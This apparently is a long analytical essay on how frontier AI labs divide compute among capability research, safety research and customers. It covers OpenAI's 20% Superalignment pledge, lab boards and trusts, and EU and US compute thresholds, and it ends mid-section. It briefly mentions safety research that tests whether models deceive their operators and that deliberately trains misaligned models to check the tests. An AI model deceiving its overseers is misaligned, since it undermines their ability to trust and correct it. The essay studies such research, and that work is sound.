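The samples are small and cover different things. OpenAI's 59 posts span ten years, so in an average year, moving one post from "capabilities" to "safety" would change its safety share by 17 percentage points before any smoothing. A post on a company's main blog is also a bigger event than an entry in DeepMind's index of papers. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. If its researchers gradually switched to posting there, Anthropic's safety share could have fallen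 in his data even if its safety work had not. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work on frontier AI than it is.

Another reader pointed out that labs keep most of their frontier capability research private but publish safety research more freely, so the share of papers about safety can overstate safety's share of the research. Better data collection can't fix this. Suppose a lab finishes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, then publishes all the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects. Half of its papers would be about safety, although safety was a tenth of its projects. If the lab became more secretive about capabilities, it would seem more committed to safety even if its mix of projects stayed the same.

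Even a complete list of projects would not show how a lab divides its chips, because a theoretical paper may need no compute while another paper may require training several large models. Finke suggests weighting each paper by its number of authors, but that would better reflect staff time, not compute. Publication counts therefore can't replace the missing compute figures for DeepMind, and Finke did not attempt them for Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs, whose research is harder to collect in one place. MiniMax's and Z.ai's prospectuses made it possible to separate final training runs from other R&D, but nobody has used them to separate safety research from capability research. These labs may put more than Anthropic's 6% into safety, or almost nothing.

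### Does safety research need more compute?

Anthropic cautions against judging a lab's safety effort by its share of chips, including Anthropic's own 6%, because it says safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team might spend months designing a test of whether models deceive their operators, then need only a modest number of chips to run it.

Simple arithmetic supports this for some kinds of research. Suppose a team runs a model through 10,000 staged situations of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all. Inference needs about a third as much computation per token as training, so the test uses about as much compute as training the same model on 33 million tokens. A training run on 10 trillion tokens would use about 300,000 times as much. Repeating the test every day for a year would take only about 0.1% of the compute in that run.

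Some automated safety research has also been cheap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each solution from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. If Anthropic's safety research costs at least $23 million a week, that budget would pay for more than 1,200 such projects in that time.

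But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. To find out whether a safety method works on the models people will use, researchers have to test it on models of that size, and sometimes train several versions to compare. Safety research then starts to need as much compute as capability research. A team with a small allocation could run many small experiments and still be unable to check whether its best ideas work at full scale.

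There is little direct evidence that safety teams are short of compute. Finke writes that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish than those elsewhere. His account is second-hand, and "resources" could mean staff as well as chips. The best-known complaint came from inside OpenAI, after the company pledged 20% of its compute to safety in 2023. Neither case shows how much useful research a safety team gave up for lack of chips, and researchers on capability teams probably want more compute too.

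Safety research may be limited by staff as much as by chips. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives labour slightly more weight than compute. Nobody has shown that safety research follows the same formula, but if it does, a rough estimate is that doubling a safety team's compute with the same staff would produce about 37% more progress, and doubling its staff with the same compute would produce about 46% more. Doubling both would double the progress. On these assumptions, adding only chips would help, but much less than a lab might expect.

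AI agents could change this balance because they use compute to do work that would otherwise require people. Anthropic says that carrying out research now takes almost no human time, though it still requires compute. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. If safety teams also give more of their work to agents, their need for compute could grow far faster than their headcount. The April experiment cost about $22.50 for each hour an agent worked. At that price, running 10,000 agents around the clock would cost about $38 million a week, more than the estimated $23 million to $33 million that Anthropic now spends on compute for all its safety research.

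How much safety that money would buy depends on what the agents can do unaided. In the April experiment, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents had a clear measure of success. Many safety problems have no such measure. If people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, thousands of agents may only produce more answers than anyone can judge.

Some critics reject automated safety research. They argue that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to solve the problem of controlling a superhuman one, and that a superhuman AI can't be trusted to help. One reader of Finke's post argues that none of the labs' safety work could prevent a catastrophe, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams. Anyone who accepts this would see no benefit in giving safety a larger share of compute. The April result slightly weakens the critics' claim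 about weaker AIs, since agents that were far from superhuman made progress on a question about supervising stronger models. It doesn't show that their methods would work on a model trying to defeat them.

A lab could learn more about whether its safety researchers are short of compute from its records of compute requests than from the share they receive. If they regularly ask for chips and don't get them, or wait much longer than capability researchers do, a lack of compute is holding them back even if their share looks generous. If they leave part of their allocation unused, a larger share would do little until they had more people or better ideas. No lab appears to have published such records.

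## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would put 20% of the compute it had secured so far into controlling superintelligent AI. It set up a new team, Superalignment, to lead the work. Ten months later it closed the team, and people who knew the team's work told a reporter that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise, which it said covered safety work across the whole company. It has published no full account of the compute it has put into this work, and the four years don't end until July 2027.

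### The promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. The company wrote that it had no way to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans would follow human intent, and that it aimed to find one within four years. Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike would lead the team.

The plan depended on compute. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good as a human at alignment research, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to have it work on aligning superintelligence. Along the way, the team would train models to help people judge the work of other models. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its tests caught them, which takes chips for training as well as for running the models. Leike posted at the time that "20% of compute is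 not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### What the team received

The fullest account of what followed is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which draws on conversations with half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team. OpenAI gave each team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said that Superalignment's regular budget was far below 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

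The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a problem that Anthropic's Claude agents worked on in April 2026. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The refused requests suggest that the shortage was real, although Kahn doesn't report how often capability teams' requests were refused.

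Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman. Sutskever had voted for the firing and then publicly regretted it. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the board crisis didn't cause the whole shortfall, and OpenAI may never have budgeted for the promise.

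Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. According to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time. He also wrote that his team was "sometimes [...] struggling for compute". This supports the other accounts, but he gave no figure. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

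Two years later, in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* reported that the team had received 1 to 2%. Their investigation was mainly about whether people close to Altman trusted him. It drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Both men had since founded their own AI companies, so they had an interest in how OpenAI looked, but the compute figure may have come from other people.

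### OpenAI's replies

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by thanking him and describing their plans for safety work. In Kahn's summary, they would put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical methods for making later, more powerful ones safe. This change could explain where some of the compute went, because testing a model before release is also safety work, even if it isn't what the Superalignment team was doing.

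On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI about the promise. Their first question, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), was whether the company planned to honour its commitment. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage of its compute was going to safety research if not.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in the company's reply that OpenAI was still upholding the commitment, which it had "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not just to one team. He didn't say how much compute safety had received in the year since the announcement. At about the same time, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety across the company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

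By then several versions of the promise were in circulation:

| Version | 20% of what? | Over what period? | For what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, opening summary | Compute secured to date | Not stated for the compute | The new team's effort to solve the problem within four years |
| OpenAI's announcement, main text | Compute secured to date | The next four years | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
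| The senators' question | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply | Computing resources secured by July 2023 | A "multi-year period" | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon kept the limit to compute secured by July 2023, but Altman's post left it out. Anyone who read only Altman's post could reasonably think that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute. The senators had already described the promise that way in their question, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns* summarised the company's answer as a pledge of 20% of its computing resources. OpenAI benefited from the confusion because its promise sounded more generous than it was, while the actual commitment required much less compute.

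### What the wording allows

The original announcement gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the compute was never meant for a single team. The company called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. Kahn's sources understood the promise as one made to the team. That is also a natural reading of the opening summary, where OpenAI announced the team and the compute in the same sentence.

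But Kwon's version also covers other kinds of safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and said the team's work would be in addition to its existing work on current models and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Checking ChatGPT for biased answers is a safety effort, but it has little to do with controlling an AI much smarter than people. If OpenAI counts such work towards the 20%, its promise is easier to keep than the one it made in 2023.

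The word "secured" is unclear too. It might mean only the chips that OpenAI was using in July 2023, or it might include capacity that cloud providers had agreed to supply later. OpenAI published neither number, and the second could be several times the first for a company that has just signed a large contract.

OpenAI also didn't explain how the compute would be spread over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. The choice would greatly affect how much research the team could do early on. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still kept to its promise.

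Finally, OpenAI did not appoint anyone to measure the compute. Kahn's source said the company never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%, so even the team's leaders would have had trouble proving a shortfall. After the team closed, OpenAI created a new safety group led by board members including Altman, and Engadget noted concerns that the company was policing itself.

### A fixed promise in a growing fleet

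If a company's computing power quadruples every year, a fifth of what it had at the start soon becomes a small share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later, about 17 times as many. The table below shows what four readings of the promise would have required. Epoch AI has no estimate for July 2023, so the table uses the end of that year as the base.

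| Reading of the promise | H100-equivalents for safety | Share of fleet, end of 2023 | Share of fleet, end of 2024 | Share of fleet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet, in use for all four years | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 fleet in each year | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 2% of the 2023 fleet for three years, then 14% | 2,060, then 14,420 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
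| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20,600, rising to 349,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Even the most generous reading of the promise as a fixed amount of compute, 20,600 H100-equivalents, comes to little more than 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The share has probably fallen since, because OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its computing power also triples, the same amount will be about 0.4% of the fleet by the end of 2026.

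The base for the 20% could be smaller or larger than estimated. If OpenAI's fleet doubled in the second half of 2023, a fifth of the July fleet would be about 10,300 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the late-2025 total. If "secured" covered every chip that arrived by the end of 2024, a fifth would be about 77,000, or 4.4%. In either case, the promised compute would be far below 20% of the late-2025 fleet.

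The share also depends on whether the promise is measured in computing or electrical power. By OpenAI's own figures, its electrical power rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over the same two years, less than tenfold. Power grew more slowly than computing because newer chips do more computing with each watt. A fifth of the 2023 power would be 40 megawatts, about 2% of the late-2025 total. A safety team with a fixed power allowance would therefore have kept nearly twice the share of a team with a fixed amount of computing, provided it could replace its chips with newer ones.

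By the end of 2025, the fixed promise had become very easy to keep. If OpenAI had promised the equivalent of one year's use of a fifth of its 2023 fleet, spread over four years, its whole late-2025 fleet could have done that much computing in a little over four days. If it had promised a fifth of the 2023 fleet for all four years, the late-2025 fleet would have needed about seventeen days.

OpenAI may therefore have been meeting the fixed promise by late 2025 without making safety a high priority. EconoTimes puts safety research at 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute. If OpenAI gave safety research the same share and used half its total compute for R&D, safety research would have had about 52,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the 20,600 in the first row of the table.

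OpenAI could add much more by counting its monitoring system. Constantin reported that monitoring takes an extra 20% of the compute used by the work being monitored, a figure unrelated to the 20% promise. At that rate, if the monitored work used 103,000 H100-equivalents, about 6% of the late-2025 fleet, monitoring it would take another 20,600. Under Kwon's broad definition, that alone could match a fifth of the 2023 fleet without any new research into controlling superintelligence.

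A company has good reason to promise a fixed amount of compute. At $2 an hour each, 20,600 H100-equivalents would cost about $360 million a year, a large but predictable sum. A fifth of the compute OpenAI plans to buy in 2026 would cost about $10 billion. No one at the company could have known in 2023 whether safety researchers would have a sensible use for that much.

But a fixed amount of compute is a poor fit for this kind of research because the newest models keep growing. A team with 20,600 H100-equivalents could have run very large experiments by 2023 standards. By 2026, the same chips might not be enough to train even one full-scale model for a safety test.

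### Did OpenAI break its promise?

The evidence that the Superalignment team received far less than 20% is fairly strong. All of Kahn's sources agreed on it, Leike complained under his own name of struggling for compute, and *The New Yorker* later reported a figure consistent with both. The share is still far below 20% when measured against OpenAI's earlier, smaller fleet. If the fleet grew steadily through 2024, 2% of it that spring would have been only about 3% of the fleet at the end of 2023.

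Kahn's sources were anonymous, and any who had worked on the team would have had reasons to blame its failure on a lack of chips. But they also took a risk by speaking to Kahn, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to reclaim the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never done so. OpenAI could have answered by disclosing the team's budget, but it did not respond to Kahn.

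Whether the company broke its promise is harder to settle. Kwon's defence requires only that other teams' safety work counts and that OpenAI has until July 2027. The announcement partly supports the first condition and plainly includes the second. A share of 1 to 2% in the first year would match the slowest schedule that Kahn's source described, in which most of the compute would arrive between July 2026 and July 2027.

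The weakness of this defence is that OpenAI closed, with three of the four years left, the team it had called its chief bet. If OpenAI meant to supply most of the compute at the end, it would need researchers ready to use it. It may have had them on other teams, including the members it reassigned, but it hasn't said which teams inherited the work or the compute. It also refused requests for extra chips while the team was far below the promised level. The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI treated its most prominent safety team much worse than the announcement led people to expect, though it may still keep the promise as literally worded.

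The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI didn't settle whether the company delivered the promised compute either. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the company's original purpose as a non-profit. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and became more of a product company over time, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Her testimony fits with Leike's complaint about the company's priorities, but it describes OpenAI's culture, not how it divided its compute. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

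### Lessons for other voluntary pledges

OpenAI's public promise apparently had little force inside the company. The team still had to compete for chips every quarter, and its position seems to have depended on Sutskever being there to argue for it. If OpenAI had set the compute aside in July 2023, for example by giving the team control of its own cluster, its leaders would have had to take chips away openly. As it was, they could turn down one request after another.

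The public learned about the shortfall late and by accident. Kahn's report came out ten months after the announcement, when the team no longer existed, and no figure for the team's share of compute appeared for almost two more years. If the team's leaders had stayed, or if former staff had kept quiet to protect their equity, outsiders might still believe that a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute had gone to Superalignment.

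This one case is weak evidence about how other labs would behave, especially because OpenAI was in an unusual position in 2023. Its board fired its chief executive four months after the promise, and one of the Superalignment team's two leaders took part in the firing. The case also doesn't show that more compute would have solved the problem the team worked on. With 20,600 H100-equivalents, a team of about 25 would have had more than 800 per member and might have struggled to use them all well. The reported refusals suggest only that the team could have used more compute than it got.

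In September 2026, OpenAI released a chart of changes in its GPU allocation. In the week after it moved its Astra model into more secure environments, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

OpenAI can therefore track its allocation by type of model from week to week. Separating safety research from other research takes more judgement, but Anthropic has published an estimate of that split. To show whether it is keeping its promise, OpenAI would need to publish how much compute it had secured in July 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and which projects it counts.

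## Who decides, and what do boards see?

Executives, not boards, divide the compute at the labs whose methods are best known publicly. At OpenAI, two research leaders rank research projects and assign chips accordingly. At Google, senior managers divide it among cloud customers, the company's own products and its AI researchers. A board could ask for the figures or reject a plan, but no lab appears to have said publicly that its board does either. OpenAI and Anthropic have also set up special bodies to protect their missions, but their main known powers concern directors and model releases.

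### How OpenAI ranks its research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a 2025 podcast interview (Core Memory, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*) that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, review about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them all. They allocate compute according to the ranking, which also shows the research staff of about 500 the company's priorities. Chen said the hardest decision is telling a team that OpenAI can't fund its project for now. He also said that exploring new ideas takes more compute than training the models OpenAI releases, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for 2024.

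Researchers try to get around the ranking. Chen said they are "very creative" in the backroom deals they try to make for GPUs. A director who saw only the official ranking might therefore be slightly wrong about where the chips went, and records of actual use would be more reliable.

The reviews are more frequent than the quarterly team budgets that Kahn described in Fortune (2024). Both may belong to one system, in which each team gets a quarterly budget and the reviews cover its projects.

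It is less clear who decides how much compute research gets in the first place. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the company's most intense internal conversations are about allocating compute. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports that he complained in a company video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research. He has since come to oversee ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the building of new infrastructure, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. He therefore runs both the supply of chips and the products that compete with research for them. Altman, as chief executive, presumably makes the final decision.

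### Three claims on every Google chip

Google's search business, its cloud business and its AI researchers all want the same TPUs, according to a Bloomberg report by Julia Love, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Google told her it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing today's customers and users against long-term research, but didn't say who runs it. Sundar Pichai, the CEO of Google and its parent, Alphabet, has said company leaders focus on giving DeepMind what it needs to build cutting-edge models, because everything else Google does depends on those models.

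This priority may have reduced Google's sales. In remarks quoted by ARPU, Pichai told investors that cloud revenue "would have been higher" if Google had been able to meet demand. But Google has also sold chips that DeepMind could have used. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go to Anthropic in direct sales. Google can't reassign those chips if DeepMind needs more in 2027.

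Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind from Demis Hassabis in August 2026. According to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Google spokesperson said he would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. He had already been DeepMind's main contact with Google Cloud, and one of Cai's sources said senior managers there expected his promotion to ease their disputes with DeepMind over TPUs. Kavukcuoglu has reported to Pichai since becoming Google's chief AI architect in 2025, so Pichai would probably settle any dispute the two divisions couldn't.

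People without executive titles can influence how a lab uses its chips. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin holds no such title, but according to another of Cai's sources, he has pushed resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Brin also sits on Alphabet's board, so at least one director probably has a good idea of where some of the compute goes.

Google's system for allocating chips to researchers has become more centralised. Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, used to give each researcher credits to buy chips on an internal market where prices moved with demand. Some pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google still sets aside chips for individual researchers, but fewer are available while a large model is training. According to Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, the company paused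 some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of one such training run, and some people abandoned their work. Dai said that people who want more chips now often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

Dai and most of the other former employees in the Advisor Perspectives article now run or work for startups, which gives them a reason to make life at Google sound frustrating. They also weren't discussing safety research specifically. But if managers favour work that helps the next model, a safety project whose benefits are five years away is likely to have trouble getting chips, even if nobody at the company opposes safety work.

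### Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX

Outsiders know less about who divides the compute inside Anthropic. The company's software assigns jobs to its different chips, but people must decide which jobs matter most. EconoTimes reported, however, that Anthropic estimated how much of one week's research compute went to safety and how much to AI-driven R&D. Its managers could presumably prepare the same figures for directors every quarter.

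Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but controls more than half of the votes, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). He promised Meta's Superintelligence Labs their large supply of compute, and if the directors objected to how he used the company's chips, he could vote to replace them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. Requiring boards to approve the division of compute would do little to restrain either man, but each would at least have to tell his directors how compute is divided.

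### Seeing, advising and refusing

An oversight body could have the right to see the compute figures, to give its opinion before management decides, or to veto the decision. Only a veto can stop a decision, but it is hard to use well without the figures.

The boards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies have all three powers in law. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a board directs the company's business and directors can inspect records that bear on their duties. Whether either board has used these powers on compute is unknown. The other bodies have narrower powers:

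| Body | See compute figures | Advise | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | No express right found | Through directors it appoints | Only by replacing directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No express right found | Reviews safety practices | Can halt a model's release, not a compute plan |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can request information | Trustees often attend board meetings | Only by replacing directors it elects |
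| Anthropic's founders, through their special share | None from the share itself | None from the share itself | Only by replacing directors the trust doesn't elect |

The OpenAI entries follow the terms that Delaware's attorney general published in October 2025, when she agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. The non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the company that runs the business and can remove them. At the time, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation offered little independent judgment.

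The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI handles safety when it develops and deploys models, and it can halt a release. The terms don't mention the division of compute, but the committee could still affect that division indirectly. If it blocked a model because the safety team lacked the chips to test it properly, management would have a strong commercial reason to give the team more chips next time. This would help with testing before a release, but not with research on models that don't exist yet, which was the Superalignment team's job.

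The members of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says it doesn't expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wants them to focus on extreme events, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders have incentives to test future models for catastrophic risks and not just to be first to market. Moving chips between teams for a week is a day-to-day decision. Halving the safety team's compute for a year might count as a long-range issue, but Anthropic doesn't mention compute or budgets in its description of the trust.

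The trustees have a better claim to the figures. They can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust. The company can withhold information for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding effort far out of proportion to the benefit. Neither example seems to apply here, because a table of how much compute went to research, safety and customers needn't name any customer, and Anthropic has already prepared part of one. The trustees could also comment publicly if the figures worried them, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish a report like it every year.

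Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Advance notice gives the trust time to act through its directors. The same requirement could cover a large, lasting cut in safety research, but loops doesn't mention anything like that.

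The trust's influence depends on having enough trustees and directors, and in 2026 it was short of both. Weinberg and Pau found that it had three trustees in August instead of the usual five, after one left to become an Anthropic executive. In early October, according to loops, one of the four board seats that the trust fills was vacant, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided the outcome if the trust's three directors had voted for more safety compute and the other three against it.

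The public offering in November added the founders' share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors other than the trust's, according to Anthropic's registration statement. Shareholders don't normally vote on how a company uses its chips, so the share matters mainly because it helps the founders stay in charge. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain, for 90 days, in the company that holds the share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

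Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they hold the share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the trustees could replace directors over a compute decision only if the founders or the employees allowed it.

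Even a clear legal power can fail in practice, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Altman. A board that tried to dismiss a chief executive over how many chips the safety team gets would probably find it even harder to win over staff and investors.

### The case for leaving it to management

Compute allocation can change faster than a board can meet. OpenAI, for example, took only a week to cut the chips allocated to its Astra-class models. Requiring board approval might have delayed that change, which accompanied a security measure. A lab may also need to move chips within hours when a data centre fails or a new product attracts more users than expected.

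Directors also know much less about the research. Chen and Pachocki, who do this work full time, find it difficult to compare 300 projects. A director who reads a summary four times a year would have little basis for moving a project from 40th place to 20th. Researchers whose projects ranked low might also start lobbying the board.

Compute figures can be commercially sensitive. A list of chips by project would show a competitor what a lab plans to build and how soon. Forlini reported that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, could learn about its compute requirements and use the information in their own strategies. Directors can also have conflicts of interest. One of the directors elected by Anthropic's trust resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes that such a conflict was the reason.

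Secrecy is the weakest of these objections where a board is concerned. Directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets, and they routinely see merger plans and unreleased products. They also need only the totals for capability research, safety research and customers, from which a competitor would learn much less than from a list of projects.

### What a board could approve

Boards routinely approve capital budgets without choosing each machine, and they could treat compute the same way. Anthropic has begun leasing data centres of its own, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years, according to Forlini. A board considering a commitment of this size could reasonably ask what share of the chips management intends to use for research, safety and customers.

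Many important allocation decisions also last much longer than a week. OpenAI turned down the Superalignment team's requests over several months. Google paused research projects for about a quarter, and its sales of TPUs to Anthropic will affect DeepMind's supply for years. Allocation mistakes can also hurt a lab. Two of Cai's sources said that a limited supply and disagreements among Gemini's leaders had left too little compute for areas such as coding, and by August Google had delayed its flagship model by two months because the model lagged behind rivals in coding. A quarterly report could have shown the board any of these decisions in time to question it.

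One workable arrangement would be for the board to approve a range for each use and for management to report any departure from it. Take a lab with 100,000 chips that normally gives 6,000 of them, or 6%, to safety research. Its board sets a minimum of 5%, averaged over a quarter of 13 weeks. Before a big launch, managers cut the safety team to 2,000 chips:

| Length of the cut | Safety's average share for the quarter | Must management tell the board? |
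|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5.4% | No |
| 3 weeks | 5.1% | No |
| 4 weeks | 4.8% | Yes |
| 6 weeks | 4.2% | Yes |

Managers could respond to an emergency without asking anyone, but they would have to explain themselves if they kept the team short of chips for most of a quarter. They could still meet the average by giving the team many chips in the last week, when it had no experiments ready to run. The board would therefore need to see how many chips the team was offered, how many it used, and which requests management refused.

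More board involvement wouldn't necessarily increase safety research. Directors who answer to ordinary shareholders might ask why the chips in safety's 6% weren't earning money, especially if they had heard that a chip shortage was holding back sales. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive doesn't extend to delaying the next training run unless the board answers to something other than the share price. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are meant to make their boards answer to something else, so having the board approve ranges is more likely to protect safety research at those two companies than at Meta or SpaceX.

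A board would also depend on management for the numbers. OpenAI's directors said they dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with them. A board with similar doubts could have its internal auditors compare management's report with the records of which jobs ran on which chips. The auditors would still need a definition of safety research that management hadn't written in its own favor.

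## What must labs tell governments and investors?

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a lab to report how it divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record the compute used for each model, and signatories to a code of practice under the Act agree to give their risk managers enough compute. State laws in California and New York deal with catastrophic risks and safety incidents. Securities law, which is meant to protect investors, produces the closest thing to a lab-wide breakdown.

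### Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Lawmakers wanted to identify the most powerful models without testing every one. They chose to count the arithmetic operations used in training, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10^25 operations. The California and New York laws set the threshold at 10^26, ten times as many.

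Developers can estimate the number of operations used in training in two ways, which the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* calls hardware-based and parameter-based. The first multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. For an ordinary language model, the usual formula for the second is 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of training tokens. By this formula, a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes just over 10^25 operations to train.

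The EU and California count a model's compute slightly differently. The EU total covers work meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's covers the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each total covers a single model, so it leaves out compute used to serve customers or for research that feeds into other models.

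These thresholds are also small next to a leading lab's fleet. A lab training on a million H100-equivalents at 25% utilisation would pass the EU threshold in about eleven hours and California's in under five days. Training a model just over California's threshold would therefore use about 1.3% of the computing that fleet could do in a year. Two labs could each train such a model and have to file the same reports with California, even if one gave a third of its remaining compute to safety research and the other gave none.

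Compute thresholds are becoming less reliable even for picking out powerful models. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that giving a model ten times as much compute when it runs can help as much as three to ten times as much training. On that estimate, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half of California's threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.5 to 5 × 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 has the opposite problem of catching too many models. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

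### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

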